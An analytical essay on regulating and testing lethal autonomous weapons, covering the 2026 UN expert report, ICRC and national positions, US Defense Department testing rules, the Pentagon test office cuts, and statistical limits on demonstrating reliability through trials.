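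The terms were not kept. On 3 September, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms in the law of war (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). According to a UN transcript, another delegation proposed a way around this, arguing that the terms have separate technical meanings, so what matters is that a weapon be "sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform the human judgment". This test is sensible because it ties the threshold to what the commander has to decide.

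The group adopted its report by consensus that weekend, without the disputed words. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. It blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for weakening the text.

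Losing the requirement of predictability matters more than losing the proposed prohibition, which mostly restated the law of war's existing ban on attacks with weapons whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The predictability requirement would have applied much earlier, while engineers could still redesign the weapon. The remaining requirement, as the chair summarised it in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, is that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances "can be understood". He had earlier explained that understanding is difficult to ensure. Read literally, the requirement could be met if the manufacturer's engineers could work out how the weapon would behave, even if the officer who launched it had no idea.

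The report's definition may be broader than its requirements. It covers combinations of weapons and technological components capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without a human operator's intervention, in a way that results in loss of life. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the word "capable" could bring in sensors and software merely because they might feed a targeting process. This is close to the wider definition CSIS wants in the United States.

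Some governments read the report narrowly. According to a UN transcript, Turkey's delegate said before the adoption that the report creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant human control. Russia told the later preparatory meeting that states should choose their own forms of control and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with the report, ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries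 had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. There will be no treaty dedicated to these weapons before 2028 unless states negotiate one in another forum.

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

The ICRC promotes the law of war but has no power to make it. Since 2021 it has called on states to adopt a different kind of rule, a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. It again called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons after the November conference.

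Predictability and reliability are easy to confuse. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle in one flight out of 20, always because it mistakes lorries carrying long pipes for rocket launchers. It is unreliable, but a commander can predict where it will go wrong and keep it away from building sites. The ICRC's proposal is aimed at a different kind of drone, such as one that has made no errors in 200 flights but responds to features of a vehicle that nobody has identified. That drone may be very reliable so far, but no one can predict what it will do when it encounters something new.

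This standard also needs a threshold, because of the word "sufficiently", but the ICRC does not give one as a number. In its August paper, the ICRC proposed two additional rules that would be easier to apply. The first would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The second would limit other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries troops in the morning and civilians in the afternoon. A weapon that targets the bus as a troop carrier may hit it after it has returned to civilian use, whereas a tank hardly ever becomes a civilian object.

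### China and France

China's published position depends heavily on whether people can stop the weapon. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed five features of the weapons it was concerned about: they are lethal, operate without human intervention for the whole task, cannot be terminated once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 it called weapons with these features "unacceptable". Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they are "secure, credible, reliable and manageable" and people can suspend them at any time.

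On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features, which leaves very little to ban. An army has no obvious reason to want a weapon that it can never switch off, and adding an off switch would exempt the weapon from the ban, however often it hit the wrong target. The condition that people can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time is stricter, since a drone that loses its radio link might not meet it. At the UN meeting in September 2026, China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a mandate that all sides could accept, but proposed no test for failure.

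France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control", according to Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*. A French admiral told the reporters that the extent of this control depends on how critical the system is and on the operational context. France, like other militaries, must therefore still decide how much control is enough for the weapons it permits.

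### Who must comply and who checks

| Text | Whom it binds | Test or threshold | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK JSP 936 | The MOD and its staff, as policy | "Suitably reliable"; no figure | The MOD |
| UK ALARP standard | The MOD, partly by law and partly by policy | Tolerable, and further effort grossly disproportionate | The MOD; the workplace regulator can censure it but not prosecute |
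| NATO principles, 2021 | Allies, politically | Testing within a defined use; no pass mark | Each ally, or NATO certification |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Endorsing states, politically | "Appropriate" safeguards; no pass mark | Each state |
| Geneva guiding principles, 2019 | Parties to the convention, politically | None | Each state |
| Geneva experts' report, 2026 | Nobody legally; the parties agreed it by consensus | People can understand the use and effects | Each state |
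| ICRC proposals | Nobody, unless states adopt them | Ban if effects are not sufficiently predictable | A treaty would have to settle this |
| China's papers, 2018 and 2022 | Nobody; they state a national position | People can suspend the weapon at any time | China |

ALARP is the only standard here backed by a body of court decisions, so it is harder for officials to redefine. Under the other official texts, each military decides what "reliable" or "appropriate" means and then judges whether it has met its own definition.

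### Three standards applied to one weapon

These statements set three different standards. The American directive requires designers to reduce risk to an acceptable level while keeping the weapon effective. ALARP requires them to keep reducing risk until the burden of a further precaution would be far out of proportion to the safety it adds. The ICRC would forbid autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict.

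Suppose an army plans to buy 1,000 attack drones that search farmland for rocket launchers. Each drone flies once. In trials, a drone attacks a civilian lorry in one flight out of 500, so the army should expect about two such attacks. If each attack kills two people, four people would die. A second camera would prevent three-quarters of the errors, saving three lives, and would add £9,000 to the price of each drone, or £9 million in total.

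Under the American standard, whether the army needs the camera depends on the error rate the reviewers accept. If they accept one error in 500 flights, the army can leave the camera off. If they insist on one in 1,000, it needs the camera, which would bring the rate down to one in 2,000, or an equally good alternative.

An ALARP assessor has to compare the camera's cost with its benefit. British officials value a prevented road death at roughly £2 million, which puts the camera's benefit at £6 million. The camera costs one and a half times that, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. ALARP would probably still require it, because the cost is hardly in gross disproportion to the benefit. If the camera cost £100,000 per drone, the total would be nearly 17 times the benefit, and the army could reasonably refuse to fit it. All of this assumes that the lorry drivers' lives count,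 which British policy leaves unclear.

The ICRC's standard may not require the camera, however little it costs. If the trials showed which lorries the drone misidentifies, and commanders can keep it away from roads where those lorries travel, then the commanders can anticipate and limit its effects. They would still have a separate duty under the law of war to take feasible precautions.

The answers change if the commander wants to send the same drones into a town where nobody has tested them. The ICRC's standard would forbid the attack, with or without the camera, because no one can say what the drones will do among buses, scaffolding and market stalls. ALARP is more flexible. An assessor could assume a pessimistic error rate, such as one in 20, and ask whether the risk is tolerable and whether any practicable precaution remains. But that rate would be a guess, and people could mistake it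 for a measurement. American reviewers should also refuse, since the directive requires sufficient confidence that a weapon will work in realistic conditions, but they decide how much confidence is sufficient.

The American standard and ALARP differ in a third version of the example, where the camera is cheap but so heavy that a drone carrying it can no longer reach the launchers. The directive does not require a precaution that defeats the mission, but ALARP has no such exemption. An assessor applying ALARP would count the lost range against the camera, including the deaths that the surviving launchers would cause, and might well also decide to leave it off. But he would have to show that those deaths outweigh the three lives the camera would save, whereas an American designer would only have to show that the drone could not meet its required range with the camera.

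The ICRC's standard has the opposite weakness. A drone that attacked every school bus it saw would be predictable enough to meet the standard, and only the other rules of war would prohibit its use. The standard makes most sense as a first test. An army should establish that it can predict a weapon's effects in a particular setting before it considers whether a further safeguard, such as another camera, is worthwhile. ALARP is the better guide to how much more to do, because it requires the army to justify not reducing the risk further. Both standards depend on an error rate measured in conditions like those of the planned attack.

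## How autonomous weapons are tested

Most of what an army knows about a weapon's error rate comes from testing. Section 3 of the 2023 directive sets out the American requirements, which apply even to weapons that the Pentagon's central test offices do not oversee. The Department of Defense lists the kinds of testing it wants but does not specify their order. Engineers normally start with the cheapest tests, because a fault in the code costs far less to fix before anyone has built the weapon.

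Suppose the US Army is developing its own version of the drone that searches farmland for rocket launchers and attacks them without an operator's approval. The drone has a camera, a small computer, a radio and a warhead. It recognises launchers with a neural network, a program that learns from labelled pictures instead of following hand-written rules.

### Requirements and code

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. For example, a requirement that a drone "reliably identify rocket launchers" can't be tested because it gives no range, light, weather or error rate. A better requirement would be that, from 500 metres in daylight, the drone must recognise at least 95 launchers in 100 and mistake no more than one farm vehicle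 in 10,000 for a launcher.

Under the directive, the Pentagon's chief technology official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of the weapon that is not AI. For the AI parts, the same official and the Pentagon's AI chief must write testable requirements for the department's ethical principles, one of which is reliability. This instruction is vaguer, even though the neural network chooses the target and so arguably needs the most precise requirements.

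Section 3 requires rigorous verification and validation of the hardware and software, including repeated cyber tests. Programmers read through the code and attack it with automated tools. In fuzz testing, for example, a tool generates random and unexpected inputs. It might give the drone an impossible latitude of 400 degrees to test whether the drone rejects the reading or flies towards it.

An AI system may have written some of an autonomous weapon's code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, encourages this but classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". At a minimum, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. Teams must also record which AI models they used to write or test software. Developers remain "fully accountable" for the code. *Pentagon sets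 procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) interprets this as a hint that staff could be in trouble if things go wrong.

The rule clearly covers an AI-written change to the code that arms the drone's warhead. It less clearly covers a change to the code that draws the search area on the operator's map, although a mistake there could send the drone to the wrong village. Someone in the programme has to decide which functions are critical, and could reasonably start with the software control categories in Military Standard 882E.

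Reviewers also have to check the code carefully. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that, according to the software modernisation lead at a Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, teams reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production, so reviewers there aren't approving it automatically. But this is one official's estimate, and it doesn't show how many faults remain in the other 30 per cent.

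The instruction exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A team could therefore build a prototype drone largely from AI-generated code and face the review only when the Army wants to buy it, by which time there may be 100,000 lines to read. Reviewers also can't check the neural network by reading it, because it consists of millions of numbers. For AI inside a product, the Department of War instead requires measurable performance benchmarks, which teams must check before deployment and monitor during use.

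### Simulation and the test bench

Next, testers fly the drone's software through thousands of simulated missions, varying the weather, the crops and the traffic. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls for a mix of live, virtual and constructive testing. People use real equipment in live tests and simulators in virtual tests. Constructive tests simulate the people as well. Simulation matters most for rare and dangerous situations, such as a bus full of children parked beside a launcher, because testers can't safely stage them on a test range.

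Testers must also check that the simulator is realistic. If every tractor in the simulator is green, 100,000 simulated flights will not reveal that a drone mistakes red tractors for launchers.

Simulation is also a good way to look for emergent behaviour, which is unexpected behaviour that arises when simple parts interact. Section 3 requires testers to analyse it. Suppose the drone attacks whichever object looks most like a launcher, provided the resemblance passes a threshold. In every test with one drone and one launcher, it picks the launcher. The Army then adds a rule that no two drones may attack the same target. When it sends 12 drones against one launcher, the first attacks the launcher and the second attacks a combine harvester, which had always passed the threshold but ranked below the launcher. Each rule works as its programmer intended, and no test with a single drone would have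 exposed the problem.

Testers cannot list unanticipated behaviours in advance, so they can only run many varied missions and look for strange results. The methods in the 2025 guidebook include automated searches for outliers and tests at a system's limits.

Engineers then do hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which they put the drone's real computer and camera on a bench and feed them artificial images and signals. This exposes faults that would not appear on a powerful office computer. If the drone's small processor takes 0.8 seconds to analyse a picture and the drone flies at 40 metres a second, it travels 32 metres before it reacts. Engineers often have to compress a neural network to fit such a processor, and compression can change the network's outputs, so the 2024 manual tells testers to consider its effects.

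### Operating states

Some of the directive's retesting rules depend on a system's operating states and its state transition matrix. An operating state is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", and the matrix shows which states the system can move between. The imaginary drone might have five states: Transit, Search, Track, Attack and Return.

| From | To Transit | To Search | To Track | To Attack | To Return |
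|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Search | No | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | No | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | No | – | Yes |
| Return | No | No | No | No | – |

The designers allow eight of the 20 possible moves. Testers need to show that those eight work and that the other 12 never happen. For example, the drone must not go straight from Search to Attack, because it checks the target's identity while tracking it.

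Suppose an update adds a sixth state, Wait, in which a jammed drone circles until its signal returns. Section 3 requires extra tests, tailored to the new state, of how the drone behaves in it. Another update might add no states but let the drone move from Attack back to Search, so that it can break off and look for another target. This changes only one cell in the matrix, but a drone that could attack one target and then stop can now keep choosing new ones. Because of this danger, changes to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole weapon under Section 3.

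The amount of retesting depends on how finely a programme divides its states. If the engineers also record whether satellite navigation is working and whether the radio is connected, the five states become 20, with 380 possible moves between them. The Department of Defense does not specify how detailed the states must be, so engineers who want to do less retesting have a reason to keep the table small.

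The table also misses retraining of the neural network, which may be the most important change. Retraining can alter what the drone identifies as a rocket launcher while leaving every state and every cell the same. Only Section 3's general rule covers this, by requiring appropriate tests after any change to make sure that critical safety features have not become worse.

### Trials on the range

In developmental trials, engineers fly the real drone over a test range, usually with a dummy warhead, and record what its software detected and why it acted. After a bad flight, they can fix the fault and fly again the next day.

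The 2024 manual adds a rule about data. Developers train the network on one set of pictures, tune it on another and check it on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set secret from the developers. It must contain no pictures from the other sets, and it should include both familiar and unfamiliar scenes. If the developers knew that this set had 40 pictures of launchers in snow, they could train for those 40 and still have a drone that fails in other snowy scenes. Developers can also gradually learn what is in the set if testers reuse the same pictures and report every mistake, so testers need to add new pictures regularly.

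In operational trials, ordinary soldiers take over and another team plays the enemy. Since the directive assumes that the enemy will adapt, the opposing team should be free to change its tactics rather than follow a fixed script. For example, it might start by jamming the radio, then put drainpipes on farm trailers as decoys after noticing that the drones look for long tubes. The manual also requires realistic attacks on the AI, including data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data that engineers use for training or testing.

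Evaluators also have to measure how well the soldiers operating a drone can predict its actions, notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. A drone that performs perfectly for its designers may do much worse when a tired corporal marks the wrong valley as its search area.

The manual mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. If the drone learned to dodge gunfire by reinforcement learning, Section 3 would still require the Army to test that skill, but the manual would not explain how.

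Guidance on developmental testing is weaker still. The Pentagon has published the 2025 guidebook and a companion, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), but programmes do not have to follow either. On an undated web page, the Department of Defense tells readers to use the guidebook and emerging guidance because formally approved policy "is not yet available".

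### After the drone enters service

Testing continues after soldiers receive the weapon. Section 3 requires the service that owns it to watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. For example, a drone trained on pictures of green summer fields might have to fight above brown fields in November. Testers call this data drift, and the manual requires them to make timely detection possible. They must also support ways of returning a malfunctioning weapon to an earlier version or a safer mode.

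The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. For a weapon that needs senior review, testers must show before fielding that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Evaluators could give the imaginary drone's developers 500 pictures of a new decoy and time how long they take to produce a corrected version that passes its tests. The directive sets no deadline, and a sensible one would depend on how fast the enemy changes its decoys.

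Rapid reprogramming also creates risks. If retraining takes one night and retesting takes two weeks, a commander who is missing targets every day will want to skip the retesting. The directive calls for automating the tests whenever feasible. Automated tests help catch known problems, such as a drone that no longer ignores ambulances, but they are less likely to reveal new ones.

### The test office and its cuts

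The services run most of these tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is outside the services, oversees their operational testing. Under the 2023 directive, DOT&E sets standards for the operational testing of autonomous weapons and approves test plans for the largest programmes. It also judges whether the weapons it oversees have had enough testing to meet the directive's standard of "sufficient confidence".

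In its annual report for fiscal year 2024, DOT&E described working with developers and users of autonomous vessels to identify the test facilities they need and to develop test methods. This work was preparation for evaluating the vessels and doesn't show how well they perform.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the deployment of the best weapons.

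Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Cutting 48 posts would save only $12 million of that, even at $250,000 each, so most of the saving would have to come from elsewhere, most likely from contractors. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, says the order also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise. Losing them could affect the testing of autonomous weapons more than losing staff, because few permanent officials are likely to be specialists in testing neural networks.

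Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Hegseth in a letter to reverse the decision, which she said would "cost service members' lives and waste taxpayer dollars" (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Nobody has yet shown that the cuts caused a particular weapon to fail, and it would be hard to show. There is better evidence that the testing office can now do less. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests of 173 weapon systems, and that the lost posts included officers who assessed individual programmes.

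The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees in 2025. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of classified programmes and of "middle tier" programmes, which use a faster purchasing route. A new attack drone could easily be developed under either kind of programme.

Hegseth ordered the office to drop work that the law does not require. Some of its duties on autonomous weapons, such as setting standards for collecting data after fielding, come from the directive and may not count as legal requirements. Under Section 3, the director also decides what retesting is needed when a weapon gets a new operating state or its matrix changes. If the office has nobody to study the drone's latest update, the Army may end up deciding what retesting its own weapon needs.

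### Whether earlier testing finds more faults

Some critics of the Pentagon think it tests weapons too late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared the Pentagon's test policies with leading companies' practices. Those companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles and keep asking users for feedback. They also use "digital twins", virtual copies of a product that engineers update with data from the real one.

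The auditors read central and service policies, visited three test organisations and examined documents from eight programmes. They found that the Pentagon had adopted these practices mainly for software and urgent purchases, and had largely not adopted them for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending. Officials in nearly half of the programmes said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy, the overall plan for buying the weapon. The eight programmes were not a representative sample, and they included a training jet, an aircraft carrier and a landing craft but no attack drone.

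GAO made 13 recommendations. It asked the Secretary of Defense, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy each to do three things: give testers a say in acquisition strategies, test in cycles with digital twins, and write agreements that secure regular feedback from users. It also asked the Pentagon's acquisition chief to require testers' advice in purchasing policy.

The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The rejection came from the Navy, which said its policy already provided for working with users. The seven agreements may also lead to less change than they appear to, since the Air Force "agreed" with two of its three recommendations while arguing that its current policy already met them, at least in part. The Navy said it would wait for new department-wide policies before changing its own policy on digital tools.

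The Pentagon also asked what the changes would cost and save, but GAO did not provide an estimate. It also did not count the faults that each approach finds. GAO based its argument on the success of companies whose products are not usually used against an enemy.

There is a good argument that testing in cycles finds more faults than a single late trial, because one fault can hide another. Suppose the Army has money for 40 flights of a drone, and a navigation fault ends half of all flights before the drone reaches the search area. In a single late trial, testers would see the drone search for targets only 20 times. If they instead flew four rounds of ten, and engineers fixed the fault after the first round, they would see five searches in that round and 30 in the rest. That would give them 35 chances to find a targeting fault, such as the drone attacking a tractor.

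Testers need to report problems promptly so that developers can fix them. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers there had typically waited for a signed final report before sharing findings, which delayed repairs. Having soldiers use a weapon early in testing also helps, because they do things that engineers would not think of, such as launching a drone from a moving truck.

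Testing in cycles is less good at showing that a finished weapon is safe. After four rounds, the Army has data from 40 flights, but only ten of them used the version it plans to buy. The soldiers may have learned to work around the drone's faults, and the developers may have adjusted it to suit the test range. The best plan is to use cycles to find faults, then freeze the design and hold a final trial with new soldiers and images the developers have never seen. For major programmes, federal law already requires an initial operational test before full-rate production, and earlier testing does not replace it.

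A drone that gets new software every fortnight never has a final version, so testers have to decide how much of the test evidence from older versions still applies to each new one.

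## What test results can prove

The Department of Defense expects testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" in an autonomous weapon, but it gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. The Arms Control Association cites the phrase in arguing that the 2023 directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop by giving developers a road map to approval.

In statistics, a statement of confidence needs both a limit on the failure rate and a measure of how strongly the evidence supports that limit. Testers can check an official's claim to be 95 per cent confident that a drone attacks the wrong target less than once in 100 attacks, but they can't check a claim that he is "confident" in the drone.

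### What a clean record shows

Suppose the Army's launcher-hunting drone hits the right target in all 20 test attacks. If the attacks are independent and the drone has a chance p of failing in each one, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)^20. A drone that fails half the time would almost never manage that, but one that fails one time in ten would manage it about 12 per cent of the time. So 20 successes can't rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

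Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent. They find the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening, and they treat any higher rate as ruled out. For n trials, that gives:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 trials the answer is 13.9 per cent. After 20 clean firings, the drone might still fail about one time in seven.

When n is large, the limit is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had never had a disaster with a particular operation and might conclude that they never would.

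The table shows how many trials in a row must succeed to support a given limit.

| Failure rate is below | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | about 2.3 million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

The number of trials needed depends much more on the failure rate to be demonstrated than on the confidence level. Going from 90 to 99 per cent confidence doubles the number of trials, but demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many.

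Some requirements therefore need far more testing than others. Testers could show that the drone recognises 95 launchers in 100 with 59 sightings of launchers, all correctly identified. They would need 29,956 sightings of farm vehicles, without a mistake, to show that it mistakes no more than one in 10,000 for a launcher. The requirement that protects farmers therefore needs about 500 times as much evidence as the one that makes the drone useful, although a drone can pass many tractors on one flight, so testers wouldn't need 30,000 flights. If money is short, managers will be tempted to test launcher recognition properly and simply assume the drone meets the farm vehicle requirement.

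A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good weapons. If the limit is one failure in 100 and the drone really fails only once in 1,000, it has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 299 attacks. Testers can allow for bad luck by planning a longer test, for example 473 attacks with one failure permitted. But they have to choose the rule beforehand, because they can't claim 95 per cent confidence if they keep testing until the figures look good.

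### When the conditions change

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the conditions are like those of real use, and the weapon stays the same.

Trials on a test range can easily fail to be independent. If a drone flies over the same six tractors 300 times in one afternoon and ignores them every time, the result is closer to six independent trials than to 300. Six trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent. More flights over those tractors would add very little evidence compared with one flight over 20 unfamiliar ones.

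Weather and terrain cause a different problem, because a neural network that does well on familiar images can do badly on unfamiliar ones. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a study of civilian driving, trained several kinds of object detector only on clear daytime scenes and then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. A detector called DETR came last on the study's robustness index, with 0.6859.

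The researchers also checked whether each detector's stated confidence matched how often it was right, and the YOLO family of detectors matched most closely. This matters because weapon designers often set a confidence threshold, such as attacking only when the detector is 90 per cent sure. If a detector that reports 90 per cent confidence is right nine times in ten in sunshine but six times in ten in fog, the threshold will give less protection in fog than testers measured in sunshine.

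A change of setting can change which system performs best. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares programs that look for landmines in pictures from drones and ground robots. The programs ranked differently in new settings than on familiar kinds of image, and larger models did not consistently cope better with the change. An army that compares two drones only on a desert range could therefore buy the one that performs worse in a forest.

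Mechanical engineers can often show that a design will hold up in use by testing it under harsher conditions than they expect. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry 30. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software usually lacks this continuity. It fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when some stress gets too high. A drone that ignores a school bus in fog and in snow might still attack one that has a ladder on its roof in bright sun.

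### Camouflage and an enemy who adapts

Researchers have begun to run tests like these on military vehicles. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used real photographs of 15 kinds of vehicle, with 360 for training, 150 for validation and 432 for testing. It also used pictures from the web of seven of those kinds under camouflage: 93 with foliage, 141 with netting and 69 with multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The pictures were mostly close-up and taken from the ground, so the vehicles generally remained easy to see, and the main difficulty was telling similar kinds apart.

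That difficulty matters to soldiers because the seven kinds include the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which have fought on opposite sides in Ukraine. A drone that finds every tank but confuses those two will attack its own side.

The small size of these picture sets also limits what they could prove. A perfect score on the 69 multi-spectral pictures would still be consistent with an error rate as high as about 4 per cent. The set covers four kinds of vehicle, with about 17 pictures of each, and a perfect score on 17 pictures would be consistent with an error rate as high as 16 per cent. The uncertainty could be larger, since pictures from the web may well show the same vehicle several times.

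A single average score can leave out information a commander needs. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), which covers a family of general-purpose image models, warns that such scores don't show whether a model gets worse gradually or suddenly as smoke, dust or leaves cover more of a vehicle. A classifier might be right 95 per cent of the time until leaves cover a third of the vehicle, and 30 per cent of the time after that. Its average might look tolerable, but a commander should know not to use it in a wood.

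Enemies deliberately look for the conditions in which a weapon fails. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers used image editing to give vehicles camouflage designed to fool a detector. To test whether it still worked in other places, they pasted two vehicles for each type of scene into five new backgrounds with different weather and seasons. A widely used detector's average precision, a score that rewards finding vehicles and penalises false alarms, was 99.5 per cent on the clean pictures and 38.2 per cent on the camouflaged ones.

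This was a small test on edited pictures, not painted vehicles, and the vehicles shown weren't specifically military. It also measured the less dangerous kind of error. A drone that misses a camouflaged launcher has failed, but it hasn't attacked anyone by mistake. The experiment doesn't show how easily an enemy could make a bus look like a launcher.

However, the size of the drop shows how far an enemy can shift p, which the formula treats as fixed. If the drone nearly always fails against one paint pattern, its failure rate in war depends on how soon the enemy finds the pattern and how widely they can use it.

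Testers can partly deal with this by counting attackers instead of flights. They could give 20 separate teams a month each to fool the drone. If none succeeds, the same formula gives 95 per cent confidence that no more than 13.9 per cent of similar teams would succeed. That is a weak result for an expensive exercise, and a real enemy would have more time and captured drones to study. But unlike another 1,000 flights over undisguised trucks, it would test the drone against adversaries who adapt, as the directive requires.

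Updates break the remaining assumption, that the weapon stays the same. Suppose the drone flies 250 missions without failure, then attacks a tractor, and engineers correct the fault. Testers can't continue the count to 299, because the corrected drone is a different system. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the new version for a long time without failure. Testers can reuse old evidence if they can show that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. They could plausibly show this for a new map display, but it is much less plausible for a retrained neural network.

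### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Even if nothing changes, there is a practical limit to what testing can prove. Two papers from 1993 make this argument, mainly about civil aircraft and other dangerous machinery.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli start from a realistic requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would average about ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

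The two NASA researchers then consider whether engineers could find faults, fix them and extrapolate from the improvement. They use data from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 corrections. But the later faults would appear so rarely that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

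Another possibility is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two of them agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. Engineers could then measure each version's failure rate and calculate the much lower combined rate. But an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson cast doubt on the assumption of independence. They ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. One explanation, offered by Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Two image classifiers trained on different pictures could therefore both fail on a half-hidden vehicle at dusk.

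According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours before its first failure. To justify the same odds for another billion hours, someone would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

Test results also show how slowly debugging improves reliability. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated time between failures grew from 289 time units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th, while total testing time grew from 6,380 units to 74,364. Nearly 12 times as much testing produced less than four times the reliability, because engineers find the most frequent faults first.

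People sometimes apply this argument too broadly. Nobody requires a combat drone to fail only once in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have looser safety requirements than civil ones, because a simple and conservative design may be easier for the enemy to defeat. Testers can demonstrate a failure rate of one in 100, and with enough money one in 1,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that readers had credited them with a fixed limit such as one in 10,000. They had meant only that each claim, at each level of confidence, requires a certain amount of testing.

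The argument matters much more when the requirement is strict. Under the Pentagon's risk matrix, a fatal mishap counts as Improbable only if its chance over a weapon's life is below one in a million. To show that by testing alone at 95 per cent confidence, the Army would need to run an air-defence battery through about three million service lives without a fatal mishap. An assessor who rates a complex software hazard Improbable is therefore relying on something other than test results.

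Civil standards have handled this in different ways. The aviation authorities decided that no available method could estimate software error rates with enough confidence, so their standard gave guidance on good practice instead of setting error rates. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this replaces a proof nobody can provide with a method that doesn't prove the software is reliable enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to show ultra-high reliability that way.

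### Simulation

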